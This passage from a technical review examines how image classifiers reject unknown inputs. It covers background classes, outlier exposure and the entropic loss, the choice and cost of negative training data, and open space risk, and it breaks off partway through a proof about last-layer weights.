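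The length of training also mattered. In protocol 1, Palechor and colleagues found that an ordinary network had a correct classification rate of 54.3% after 20 epochs and 32.6% after 120, at one false acceptance per 100 unseen images. The background class reached 42.0% at its own best stopping point. Early stopping did not help the ordinary network in protocol 2. The researchers used negatives to choose when to stop.

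Bisgin and colleagues also tested PROSER, which makes artificial negatives by mixing known images. Applying it to the ordinary network changed the AUROC on unseen classes from 0.881 to 0.880 in protocol 1, from 0.773 to 0.798 in protocol 2 and from 0.801 to 0.795 in protocol 3. Artificial negatives avoid the risk of learning the peculiarities of real ones, but this did not by itself consistently improve rejection of unseen classes.

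### One region or too little weight

Bisgin and colleagues suggest that the background class did worse than the entropic loss because it forces all negatives into a separate part of feature space. They add that their class weights, which they used only with the background class, may have contributed.

In protocol 1, the negatives counted about 44 times as much under the entropic loss as they did with a background class. They made up 69,680 of the 185,898 training images, so they had 37% of the total weight under the entropic loss. With class weights, the background class had the same total weight as each kind of dog, which was 1/117 of the total, or 0.9%. In protocol 3, the negatives had 39% of the weight under the entropic loss and 0.7% with a background class.

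Palechor and colleagues had already suspected that the class weights were too drastic, and had suggested that more weight on the negatives might help. During training, their background-class networks gave negatives higher known-class probabilities than the entropic networks did.

The matched comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues supports this suspicion. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, a classifier with a background class, scored by its highest known-class probability, had an average AUROC of 0.9023 on image collections absent from training, compared with 0.9024 for outlier exposure. If a single region for negatives were generally a serious handicap, the background-class model should have had a lower AUROC. However, the negatives were millions of varied photographs, and a single region might do more harm when the negatives are few and less varied.

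Roy and colleagues improved their results by using a separate background output for each skin condition, which fits the explanation based on a single region. But those outputs also gave the network a diagnosis for each negative, and this extra information may account for the gain.

Neither explanation accounts for the whole gap between negatives and unseen classes. The entropic loss does not require a single background region and gave the negatives full weight, yet most of its gain did not carry over to unseen classes. A more general explanation is that the network may learn features specific to its negatives. Li and colleagues showed this with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, using a collection of small photographs called TIN-597 as negatives. Training on these photographs improved rejection of most other collections of unfamiliar objects, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different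 from photographs.

### The ranking reverses

In 2026, van den Bergh and colleagues, including all four researchers from the 2024 comparison, trained new networks on the same protocols. This time the background class was a more reliable way of using negatives than either Objectosphere or outlier exposure, which is nearly identical to the entropic loss. Their main measure was the area under the curve of the correct classification rate against the share of unseen images accepted.

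Outlier exposure and Objectosphere did worse as the negatives became more similar to the known classes. In protocols 2 and 3, they did worse than ordinary training with most scoring methods, while the background class, trained on the same images, did not. The same pattern appeared in protocol 2 with Swin-B, which has a different architecture.

The researchers trace the failures to feature length. Outlier exposure and Objectosphere both tend to shorten the feature vectors of negatives. If a hunting dog from a known class looks almost the same as one from a negative class, the network also shortens the known dog's feature vector and loses information that distinguishes it from other breeds. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this magnitude collapse. In protocol 3, differences in average feature length explained up to 38% of the variation in correct classification rates between known classes.

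The effect also appeared with handwritten digits when the negatives were chosen to closely resemble a 1 or a 9. With outlier exposure and Objectosphere, the correct classification rate for the digit 1 was between 58.1% and 88.7%, depending on the loss and the scoring method. For digits other than 1 and 9, it was above 96.7%. The other training methods had more even rates, between 83.8% and 98%.

A background class works against this shortening because negatives need a high background probability. Protocol 3 has 152 outputs, including background. If the other 151 logits are equal, the correct logit must exceed them by log(9 × 151), or 7.2, to reach a probability of 0.9. Since the gap between two logits grows with the length of the feature vector, training favors long vectors for both known images and negatives. The network may still classify a known dog as background, but training puts less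 pressure on it to erase the features that identify the breed.

This makes the background class a good match for scoring methods that use the size of the logits or features, such as PostMax, which combines the logits with the length of the feature vector. In protocol 3, the largest gain from pairing a training method with such a scoring method was 8.3 percentage points, for a background class with PostMax. Objectosphere with PostMax lost 1.2 points.

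The new result weakens the argument against a single background region, because the background class still had one when it came out ahead. It does not settle whether class weights caused the poor results in 2024, because the researchers also changed the optimiser and learning rate, and chose the stopping point by performance on validation images instead of always training for 120 epochs. The main results cover unseen classes but not new images of the negatives, so they do not measure the gap in rejection between the two. They do show that negatives can improve the rejection of unseen classes at this scale.

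In small tests with four known classes from CIFAR-10, every method that used negatives beat those that did not, by up to 5.9 percentage points. The same methods gave very different results on ImageNet, where the negatives were much harder to tell from the known classes. This difference is a reason to be cautious about the digit experiments of 2018.

### Tests with pretrained models

van den Bergh and colleagues trained every network from scratch so that it could not learn about the unseen classes beforehand. In practice, developers often start with a large pretrained model. Recent tests suggest that the gap can be much smaller with such models, but these tests use different tasks and measures, and it is harder to know what the models have never seen.

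The most direct evidence comes from *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. The researchers used an image generator to paint objects from a list of 90 unusual kinds into street photographs, then gave pretrained detectors one extra class for these artificial outliers. Twenty of the kinds also occurred in the test photographs, so the researchers removed them from the list and trained again. For comparison, they also removed 20 kinds that did not occur in the test photographs.

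The results below are average precision scores on three test sets for the DINO-DETR detector with a ResNet-50 network. Average precision ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the unfamiliar objects, places more accurate boxes around them and makes fewer false detections.

| Negatives in training | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
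| all 90 kinds | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| without the 20 kinds found in the tests | 47.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| without 20 other kinds | 48.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |

Removing the overlapping kinds reduced the gains from training on negatives, which were 24 to 37 points, by at most 1.5 points. Grounding DINO, a detector that also takes text as input, lost more on LostAndFound, falling from 29.2 to 25.6 without the overlapping kinds. But it fell to 25.1 without the 20 other kinds, so the loss seems to come from less variety in training rather than from leaving out the particular objects that appear in the test.

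This is much better than the transfer in the ImageNet protocols, but the scores cover all the unfamiliar objects in each test set, and the drop may be larger for the removed kinds alone. The detectors had also learned many everyday objects before this training. For example, some of the RoadAnomaly photographs show flocks of sheep. DINO-DETR started from weights trained on MS-COCO, which has sheep as a labelled class, so leaving sheep out of the negatives would not make them new to the network.

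Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, ran a related test on tables of measurements, with normal records as the single known class and labelled anomalies as negatives. They trained detectors on some types of anomaly, then gradually increased the share of other types in the test. They also tested TabPFN and LimiX, two models pretrained for tabular data, which take the labelled examples as input and make predictions without further training.

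When the training anomalies were far from the normal data and the unseen types were close to it, specialised anomaly detectors did best on tests that contained only familiar types. Their performance dropped sharply and fell below that of the pretrained models once a moderate share of the anomalies were unseen types. On one dataset, the specialised detector DevNet gave high scores to familiar anomalies and nearly zero to unseen ones, while the pretrained model LimiX gave high scores to both. When the training anomalies were close to the normal data, the specialised detectors did worse than the pretrained models even on tests that contained only familiar types.

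Pretraining may not be the only reason for this. CatBoost, a general-purpose method that combines many decision trees and has no pretraining, also declined less than the specialised detectors.

Large gaps still occur in other recent work. *IMPACT* (2026) reports separate results for seen and unseen anomalies in time series, which are measurements recorded over time. In one test, a method called WSAD-DT had an AUROC of 0.971 on the type of anomaly used in training but only 0.607 on unseen types. The paper's own method, designed to handle both, scored 0.996 and 0.755. A competing method, MOSAD, scored 0.745 on unseen types, and its difference from the paper's method was smaller than the variation between runs of the paper's method.

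## The non-target data needed, its cost and its substitutes

The negatives for a digit reader can be letters, photographs, smudges or anything else that is not a digit. The choice of negatives strongly affects how well the background class rejects unseen classes. The number of examples also matters, but its effect is less predictable. Suitable negatives are expensive to collect in some fields and unobtainable in others, so researchers have also looked for ways to do without them.

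### Letters protect against photographs, but not the reverse

In the 2018 digit experiments described earlier, training with handwritten letters as negatives also helped the network reject photographs of animals and vehicles. Dhamija and colleagues also trained with the photographs as negatives and report that this gave no protection against letters.

Their explanation is that letters have much in common with digits, while photographs do not. An MNIST digit is a few pale strokes on a black square. A network can reject almost any photograph by checking whether the corners of the image are black, but letters also have black corners, so the network has to learn something about the strokes to reject them.

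Suppose that one feature measures how unlike a digit an image is, and that digits score up to 1, letters around 2 and photographs around 9. A network trained on digits and photographs can separate the two with a boundary anywhere between 1 and 9, but a boundary at 5 would accept every letter as a digit. A network trained on digits and letters has to put the boundary between 1 and 2, which also rejects the photographs. With real features, photographs may also differ from digits in some way that letters don't, and then training on letters doesn't determine whether the network rejects photographs.

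Easy negatives also stop contributing early in training. Once the network gives a photograph a background probability of 0.999, the slope of the loss with respect to the background logit is only −0.001, so the photograph hardly changes the network any more. A letter with a background probability of 0.40 has a slope of −0.60, 600 times as large. Dhamija and colleagues link their result to the long-standing observation that networks learn most from "hard negatives", the negatives that are difficult to classify.

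However, negatives that look almost the same as a known class can damage the model's representation of that class. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that training on such negatives with outlier exposure and Objectosphere shortened the feature vectors of known dogs.

### House numbers as the only negatives

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested distant negatives with CIFAR-10 as the known data. Their only negatives were photographs of house numbers from SVHN, instead of the varied OpenImages photographs from their main experiment. The table gives the FPR95 on new house numbers and on five collections absent from training. As before, s₁ is one minus the background probability and s₂ is the highest known-class probability.

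| FPR95, house numbers as negatives | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | Celebrity faces | Smooth noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain classifier, no negatives | 60.5% | 62.6% | 66.4% | 83.8% | 75.7% | 52.7% |
| background class, s₁ | 0.00% | 55.2% | 64.4% | 67.9% | 0.5% | 100% |
| background class, s₂ | 0.02% | 62.3% | 67.4% | 78.2% | 18.7% | 98.5% |
| outlier exposure | 0.03% | 60.6% | 65.5% | 76.5% | 41.3% | 92.0% |

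All three trained methods rejected new house numbers almost perfectly but improved little on most other photographs. On the six test collections that also appear in the OpenImages experiment, s₂ had an average FPR95 of 62.3% with house numbers as negatives and 18.0% with OpenImages. The plain classifier in the house-number experiment averaged 64.3%, so training on house numbers barely helped with rejecting other kinds of images.

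The two noise columns suggest that the network may have learned to treat smoothness as a sign of background, since house numbers are mostly smooth areas of paint. With the s₁ score, it accepted only 0.5% of the smooth noise, which consists of soft blobs of colour, but all of the uniform noise, in which neighbouring pixels are unrelated. Bitterwolf and colleagues call the result a form of overfitting to house numbers, made possible by how easy the two groups were to separate. The negatives did not improve accuracy on the known classes either.

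On CIFAR-100, s₁ did better with house numbers (55.2%) than with OpenImages (72.0%), so even a poor set of negatives can give better results on a particular kind of unknown input. The experiment also changed two things at once, because house numbers are both less like CIFAR-10 and much less varied than OpenImages.

### Making distant negatives harder

Developers who have only distant negatives can bring them closer by blending them with known images. In mixture outlier exposure, a training image might be 70% bird photograph and 30% negative, blended pixel by pixel. With ten known classes, the network should assign 0.7 to the bird's class and divide the remaining 0.3 equally among all ten, giving 0.73 for the bird's class and 0.03 for each of the others.

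In *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025) added a penalty that keeps the logits of a blended image close to the same blend of the two original images' logits. They tested it on images of birds, aircraft and butterflies, holding out some classes as unknowns. For birds, the penalty cut the FPR95 of mixture outlier exposure from 3.5% to 0.4%, but accuracy on the known classes fell from 84.9% to 79.6%. For aircraft, accuracy on the known classes rose slightly.

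A related problem is that a limited set of negatives cannot represent the whole area where known and unknown inputs meet. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) addresses this by extrapolating from the available negatives during fine-tuning to produce more varied ones.

### More examples or more kinds

A developer with 1,000 examples of the letter A can collect 1,000 more, or collect 1,000 examples of other symbols instead. Extra A's teach the network more precisely what an A looks like. The other symbols should help it more in rejecting classes missing from training, because they widen the range of things it has learned to reject.

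Few experiments separate the effect of the number of negative examples from the effect of their variety. When Roy and colleagues added rare skin conditions to the negatives, and when Larson and colleagues added out-of-scope requests, both increased together. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) separates them most clearly. One series of training sets keeps the number of negative classes constant and reduces the number of images. Another fixes the number of images at 10% of the original collection and reduces the number of classes in steps from 1,000 to 100, so each remaining class has more images. Any change in results across the second series comes from variety, chance or the particular classes removed. The street-scene experiment described earlier also reduced variety, and performance fell slightly for one detector and more for another.

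Varied negatives do not help a background class much if each known class has only a few examples. *LORD* (Koch, Riess and Köhler, 2023) trained face recognition systems on 610 known people with three photographs each. The negatives were 1,070 other people with one photograph each, as varied as a set of that size can be. The neural network with a single background class mostly answered "unknown". It did worse than a network trained without negatives, except when fewer than one in 1,000 unknown inputs could be falsely accepted.

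The background class had over 350 times as many examples as any known person, so imbalance probably explains much of this failure, and class weights might have reduced it. A network trained with the entropic loss did better than the ordinary network on the same photographs. In two larger collections with more examples per class, the background class and the entropic loss performed about equally well.

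Developers who can sample real inputs can use the Good–Turing estimate to check roughly whether they have enough kinds. The chance that the next input is of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs seen. If a scanner log contains 1,000 non-digits and 40 kinds of mark appear in it only once, about 4% of future non-digits will be of kinds missing from the log. If another 1,000 non-digits bring the number of one-off kinds to 60, the estimate falls only to 3%. The estimate assumes that the scanner's inputs do not change, and it does not measure how well the network will reject the new kinds.

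### Gathering, storing and checking

Negatives often outnumber the known examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues used about 8.9 million OpenImages images as negatives, or about 178 for each known image. The table compares several collections. The calculations in its last two columns assume uncompressed colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and a person who checks one image every two seconds.

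| Source of negatives | Images | Storage | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O, as used by Shah | 1,600 | 0.24 GB | 53 minutes |
| WebVision, as used by Shinohara and colleagues | 2.4 million | 360 GB | 1,300 hours |
| OpenImages, as used by Bitterwolf and colleagues | 8.9 million | 1,300 GB | 4,900 hours |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 80 million | 12,000 GB | 44,000 hours |

Storage is the smaller problem, because compressed files take much less space and the figures are 49 times smaller at CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. Checking the images is harder to avoid, because large collections from the internet usually contain some of the known classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the high cost of cleaning these collections by hand as a reason to automate the work.

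Category labels make it less work to remove target images from the non-target data. The WebVision images come from Google and Flickr, and their categories match ImageNet's, so Shinohara and colleagues could filter out the bird, aircraft and butterfly categories before training. But a label normally names only the main subject, so a photograph labelled "fence" may also contain a bird.

In specialised fields, the main difficulty is finding suitable examples. The skin study used rare conditions as negatives, and each case needed a diagnosis from several dermatologists. Researchers can't download millions of such cases, and a large set of holiday photographs would be a poor substitute, because the classifier has to tell one rash from another.

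### Training time and lost accuracy

Negatives also add computing time. Bitterwolf and colleagues followed the usual schedule for outlier exposure, in which each training step processes two negatives for every known image, so it handles three times as many images as a step of ordinary training. In *GAFD-CC*, Zou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the computation needed by complex methods that train on negatives as prohibitive, and argue for methods that leave the trained network unchanged.

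For the simpler methods, developers can reduce the extra compute by adding the negatives late in training. Shinohara and colleagues trained for 90 epochs without negatives and then fine-tuned for 10 with them. With two negatives for each known image, those 10 epochs would take as much compute as 30 ordinary ones, whereas using negatives for all 100 epochs would take as much as 300.

A less visible drawback is lower accuracy on known inputs that look different from the training images. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained by outlier exposure. On images of the ten known classes under changed conditions, outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% across their test collections. The training rewards uncertainty about images unlike the known examples, and a cat in unusual conditions is also unlike them. Li and colleagues did not run this test on a background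 class, but a network that learns to reject whatever looks unfamiliar may also reject known classes in unfamiliar conditions.

### Renewal and the loss of Tiny Images

Negatives go out of date when the list of known classes changes. If a post office extends its digit reader to read the letters in postcodes, thousands of the old negatives become examples of known classes. The developers have to relabel or remove them and retrain the network. Negatives can also go out of date when the inputs change. If new forms have a printed logo that the scanner picks up, the developers may need to add logos to the negatives.

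A collection can also become unavailable. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, most earlier work on image classifiers of this kind used 80 Million Tiny Images as its negatives. The dataset's creators withdrew it after Birhane and Prabhu pointed out in *Large image datasets* (2021) that it contained offensive images.

Researchers then had to choose between a replacement, which made their results hard to compare with older ones, and a dataset that its creators no longer offered. Bitterwolf and colleagues used both so that readers could compare their results with those in earlier papers.

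### Known classes hidden among the negatives

Suppose that the developers label a large batch of scanned marks as background without noticing that 30% of them are digits. The network now learns from some 8s labelled "8" and others labelled "background". Under ideal conditions, this does less harm than one might expect. Let r be the density ratio between digits and true non-digits, as before, and let π be the share of digits among the negatives. If the hidden digits look just like the labelled ones, the ratio that the background class estimates becomes

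$$r' = \frac{r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi)}$$

This still rises with r, so s₁ ranks inputs in the same order. With equal numbers of digits and negatives, the shape with two loops, which has an r of 4, had a digit probability of 0.80. With π at 0.3, r′ is 2.1 and the probability falls to 0.68. For an input with an r of 0.25, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.24. The probabilities are closer together, but because their order is unchanged, a new threshold can correct for the change.

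Known-class examples hidden among the negatives cause harm when they differ from the labelled ones or belong to only a few of the known classes. If all the hidden digits are 8s, the network becomes less likely to accept an 8 but not a 3. In a large collection, even a small share can be enough. If 0.1% of 8.9 million negatives show cats, 8,900 cats are labelled "background", while CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 labelled as cats. If every image has the same weight in training, a network that cannot tell the two sets of cats apart should give the class "cat" a probability of only 0.36 when shown a cat. If the known data and the negatives have equal total weight instead, the probability is 0.99, because hidden cats make up 0.1% of the negatives and labelled cats make up 10% of the known data.

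A network may also learn to tell the labelled cats from the cats hidden among the negatives. If the two sets come from different collections, it can fit every label by recognising the collection, for example from the sharpness or colour of its images. Peng and colleagues argue that uncleaned negatives encourage networks to do this and to ignore what the image shows. Such a network may reject an ordinary cat because the photo was taken with a different camera.

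### Sorting the negatives during training

Researchers measure this problem with a benchmark in which the negatives are a mixture from the start. The labelled data are CIFAR-10, and the unlabelled data are Tiny-ImageNet, which includes some of the same classes. Test images are also sorted by what they show, so a cat counts as known whichever collection it comes from. The table gives averages over six test collections from Peng and colleagues' paper.

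| Method | Treatment of the unlabelled images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | not used | 46.0% | 0.929 |
| outlier exposure | all used as negatives | 50.5% | 0.889 |
| UDG | sorted into two groups by clustering | 36.2% | 0.938 |
| ET-OOD | sorted into two groups by clustering | 22.8% | 0.963 |
| predictive sample assignment | sorted into three groups by score | 13.1% | 0.975 |

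Outlier exposure with the uncleaned mixture did slightly worse than using no negatives, although the first two rows come from separate comparisons and the training may have differed. The two clustering methods group similar images. If one known class dominates a group, they add the group's unlabelled images to that class, and they use the remaining images as negatives. Early in training, when the features are poor, this puts many images in the wrong group, and the errors carry over into the next round.

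Peng and colleagues' own method, predictive sample assignment, first trains the network for 30 epochs on the labelled images. It then calculates every image's energy score, with the sign reversed so that known images tend to score higher. An unlabelled image that scores above the 90th percentile of the labelled images joins the class the network predicts for it. One that scores below the 30th percentile becomes a negative, and the method discards the doubtful images in between. It repeats this sorting every epoch, and finally trains a network again on the last selection.

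For example, if the 90% mark is at 14 and the 30% mark is at 9, an unlabelled cat scoring 15 is labelled a cat, a bridge scoring 5 becomes a negative and a lynx scoring 11 is discarded. FPR95 rose from 13.1% to 20.5% without the discard group, and to 19.0% without the second round of training.

The lower threshold also controls how many negatives the network gets. With the upper threshold at 90%, moving the lower one changed the FPR95 as follows:

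| Lower threshold (share of labelled images below it) | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 49.1% | 34.9% | 23.9% | 19.3% | 13.7% | 13.1% | 14.2% |

Most of the benefit comes by the 10% mark, and the curve is nearly flat after that. A higher threshold also admits harder negatives and more hidden cats, so the comparison does not test quantity alone.

The method probably discards many of the hardest true negatives, such as the lynx, which are the images the network should learn the most from. A network cannot easily separate a lynx from an odd-looking cat before it has learned the difference. Outlier mining has the same problem, because it searches a large pool for the negatives that the network comes closest to accepting. Any cats left in the pool are among the first images it picks.

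The choice of thresholds strongly affects FPR95. When the upper threshold was 60% instead of 90%, too many unlabelled images joined the known classes, and FPR95 reached 87% at one setting. The pair that Peng and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 has the lowest test FPR95 of the pairs they tried. A developer with no unknown inputs to test on would find it harder to choose such a good pair. The gain over outlier exposure was smaller when CIFAR-100 was the known data, with FPR95 falling from 80.1% to 60.4%.

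### Unlabelled inputs from deployment

The log of a digit reader already in use can supply negatives. It contains the letters, stains and stray marks that the device actually scans, in roughly the right proportions, and new entries keep it current as the inputs change. Because the log also contains digits, training on it requires a method that can learn from a mixture of digits and non-digits. WOODS, which Shah tried on apple leaves, is one such method, and predictive sample assignment could be another.

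All such methods need labelled examples that represent the known classes as they appear in use. If the labelled digits come from one country and the scanner receives mail from another, a 7 with a bar through it may be common in the scanner's log but rare among the labelled examples. The density ratio then makes barred 7s look like background, and the network learns to reject them. Including some labelled examples from the scanner itself would reduce this risk.

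The method also cannot help before the system is in use, and a log contains few examples of rare inputs. If a dangerous kind of unknown appears once in a million scans, the developers may have no example of it when they need one.

### Mixtures of known examples

PROSER, described earlier, makes its negatives by mixing the internal features of images from different known classes. Koch and colleagues studied this approach with several kinds of classifier. They take the feature vectors x_i and x_j of two examples from different classes and label their mixture as unknown:

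$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad 0.4 \le \lambda \le 0.6$$

Even if the space about halfway between two classes belongs to neither, as this method assumes, it may belong to a third class. If the features of 7s lie between those of 1s and 9s, a mixture of a 1 and a 9 can look just like a 7, and training on it as an unknown makes the network reject real 7s. Koch and colleagues call this the occupation problem. To avoid it, they keep a mixture only if its distance from the centre of every known class is greater than α times the average distance between class centres.

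They tested the mixtures on CIFAR-100, with 60 known classes and 20 unseen ones, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The results depended on the classifier:

- A neural network with a single background class did not benefit.
- With the entropic loss, the mixtures raised a neural network's AUROC by up to 4%. The gains were mainly at limits looser than one false acceptance per 100 unknown inputs.
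- An extreme value machine, which models the edge of each class from the training examples nearest to other classes, did better with mixtures than with real negatives.
- A nearest-neighbour classifier got worse with unfiltered mixtures but gained up to 3.4% in AUROC with strict filtering.

The effect of quantity also varied. The entropic network's AUROC rose steadily as the number of mixtures grew, but with the strictest filter it began to fall once there was more than one mixture per known example.

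For a background class in a neural network, Koch and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that mixtures are an excellent substitute for real negatives and a cheap way to find out whether collecting real ones is worthwhile. Bisgin and colleagues also found no consistent gain from PROSER on ImageNet.

### Background regions of the known images

A photograph of a bird also shows branches, sky and leaves. Song and colleagues used such background regions as negatives for classifiers with few training images. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes the features of these regions from inside the network, which avoids cutting up the images.

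Before the network averages its features into one vector, it has a separate feature vector for each position in a grid over the image. Ye and colleagues apply the trained classifier to each position. Where the probability of the correct class is below a threshold, they treat that position as background. For a bird on a branch, the positions on the bird should give "bird" a high probability and those on the leaves a low one. The threshold is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for the collections with more classes. Fine-tuning then shortens the feature vectors z of the background positions with the penalty

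$$\max(\lVert z \rVert - \mu,\; 0)$$

where μ is a length between 1 and 3, depending on the dataset. The network has no background output. The developers reject images with a score based on energy.

The method assumes that unknown images resemble the surroundings of known objects. The next table shows how fine-tuning changed FPR95 when the known data were 100 ImageNet classes and the scoring method stayed the same.

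| Unknown images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SUN (scenes) | 47.6% | 25.9% |
| Places (scenes) | 47.2% | 36.8% |
| Textures | 50.9% | 30.0% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 30.6% | 34.6% |
| average | 44.1% | 31.8% |

The gain was largest on scenes, as the assumption predicts. The method also helped with textures, but another method, SSD+, had an FPR95 of only 8.0% on them. The first method did slightly worse than before on iNaturalist.

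Ye and colleagues say that the method is most effective when unknown images are similar in meaning to known ones. Their test collections consist mainly of scenes, textures, house numbers and wild plants and animals, so they do not test that claim very directly. An apple leaf with an unlisted disease has the same surroundings as the known leaves, and the difference is on the leaf itself. The area around a handwritten digit is even less useful, because it is blank and contains no information about letters.

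### Features synthesised from known classes

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also mixes the features of known examples, but uses the mixtures to train the network on feature length. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a network continues to train after it classifies every training image correctly. The feature vectors of each class gather tightly around the class's mean, and the means end up equally far from the overall centre and equally far from one another.

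In that arrangement, every mixture of two class means is closer to the centre than the means themselves are. If the means are at distance m and there are C classes, the distance of a mixture is

$$m\sqrt{1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(1 + \frac{1}{C-1}\right)}$$

With ten classes, a half-and-half mixture is at 0.67 m and a 90/10 mixture is at 0.89 m. BootOOD trains the network to place mixtures at one of several shorter distances, using an extra set of outputs that it discards after training. It also penalizes mixtures that point in the direction of any known class. The ordinary classification loss uses only real images of known classes.

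Wang and colleagues tested BootOOD on unknown classes that resemble the known ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it had an AUROC of 0.831 and an FPR95 of 51.0%, compared with 0.816 and 55.5% for an ordinary network scored by its highest logit. Accuracy on the known classes rose from 77.2% to 78.9%. They report that BootOOD also beat outlier exposure with real negatives on CIFAR-100, but outlier exposure did better on CIFAR-10.

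These gains are modest, and it is unclear whether they come from the intended mechanism. On CIFAR-10, feature length was the best of five scores, with an AUROC of 0.924. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was only 0.431, which is worse than guessing, and the reported result uses the entropy of the class probabilities instead. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's CIFAR-100 plots, in which known images have longer feature vectors than unknown ones. Removing the training on length lowered the AUROC by 4.2%, so the training helps somewhat even where length is a poor score.

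The method also assumes that unknown classes similar to the known ones lie between them. A "B" may lie very close to the 8s without being partway to any other digit, in which case no mixture will represent it well. Adding more mixtures would not change this, and no quantity of real negatives can guarantee coverage of every unknown class either.

### Words as negatives

Some classifiers can use words in place of negative images. Image–text models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images, convert an image and a phrase into feature vectors and measure how well they match. To build a digit reader, developers write a phrase for each digit, and the model selects the phrase that best matches the image. They can add a background class by writing phrases for other things, such as "the letter B" or "a coffee stain".

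Suppose an image of a "B" has a similarity of 0.25 to "the digit 8" and 0.22 to "the digit 3". Models of this kind multiply the similarities by a large constant, say 100, before applying softmax, so the logits are 25 and 22, and the digit 8 gets a probability of 0.95. If the list of phrases also contains "the letter B" with a similarity of 0.27 and "a coffee stain" with 0.20, the probability of the digit 8 falls to 0.12. The developers can add the probabilities of the extra phrases and use the sum as a background probability.

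A list of thousands of words takes little storage, and developers can change it without retraining the model. But it only helps if the model has learned to match those words to images. The name of a rare skin condition may hardly ever appear with a photograph in the training data, and a stray pen mark may have no name. Developers also need to check the list, because a general word such as "numeral" fits every digit and would take probability away from all ten.

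## Why the known classes can still claim unbounded space

The developers of a digit reader may collect millions of negatives, but the trained network also labels every input that resembles none of them. Training does not force the network to label inputs as background when they are far from all the training examples, so it can assign a known class throughout an unbounded region.

### Open space risk

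In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) defined "open space" as the space far from the training examples of the known classes. A classifier has no good basis for assigning a known label there, so they treated every such label as a risk. Their measure, open space risk, compares volumes.

It depends on what counts as far. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, draw a ball of radius r around each training example of the known classes. Open space is everything outside these balls, up to the edge of one very large ball that contains all the training examples. Let O be the open space, S the large ball and f(x) a function that is 1 where the classifier accepts x as known and 0 elsewhere. The open space risk is

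$$R_O = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx}$$

The risk is the accepted volume in open space divided by the total accepted volume. If a classifier accepts 10 units of volume and 9 of them are in open space, its risk is 0.9. With several known classes, *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (Feng and Pasquali, 2024) counts a point as accepted if the classifier gives it any known label.

Scheirer and colleagues chose volume, even though most points in a large space will never occur as inputs, because nobody knows where the unknown inputs will fall. They appeal to the principle of indifference, which treats all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one. A constant probability over an infinite space would add up to infinity, so they compare volumes instead. They also say that other definitions are possible.

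This form of the risk is a fraction that cannot exceed 1, so it is always finite. A variant divides by the accepted volume near the training examples instead, which gives 9/1 = 9 in the example. The finitely many balls around the training examples have finite total volume, so this ratio is infinite whenever the accepted volume is infinite. In that case, the original fraction approaches 1 as the large ball grows.

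A classifier should at least keep the ratio finite. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier definitions of open-set recognition required a provable bound of this kind. The requirement is weak, because a classifier can meet it while accepting a region a billion times larger than the one its data occupies.

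### What a boundary between two groups leaves open

Scheirer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples with a flat boundary. Their known class is dogs, and their negatives are frogs and birds. The classifier labels everything on the dogs' side of the boundary as a dog. That side is half of the entire space, and it includes a raccoon, which is not a dog and is unlike the negatives used in training.

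Nearly all of the accepted half is open space. Suppose the training data fill a ball of radius r and the boundary passes through its centre. Within a larger ball of radius R, the share of the accepted volume that lies outside the data's ball is

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^d$$

where d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, with R ten times r, the share is 0.99. In 512 dimensions, R need only be 10% larger than r for the share to differ from 1 by less than 10⁻²¹.

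More examples of frogs and birds would place the boundary between the two groups more accurately, but they would not close it on the far side of the dogs. Similarly, the negatives in a background class help place the boundaries where negatives and known examples meet, but the loss does not close those boundaries farther out, where there are no training examples.

### A proof for the last layer

For a network that ends in an ordinary linear layer, a short proof shows that a single background class fails the minimum demand in feature space. Let the logit of output k be

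$$z_k = w_k \cdot \varphi + b_k$$

where b_k is the output's constant, and suppose for now that the feature vector φ can be any list of d numbers. Class k wins at φ if z_k is higher than every other logit.

The proof uses the convex hull of the weight vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins at the vectors' positions. Its corners are the pins where the band bends.

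Suppose that class k wins at some point φ, but that w_k is not strictly inside the hull. Since w_k then lies on the hull's edge, there is some direction u in which no other weight vector reaches further:

$$w_k \cdot u \ge w_j \cdot u \quad \text{for every output } j$$

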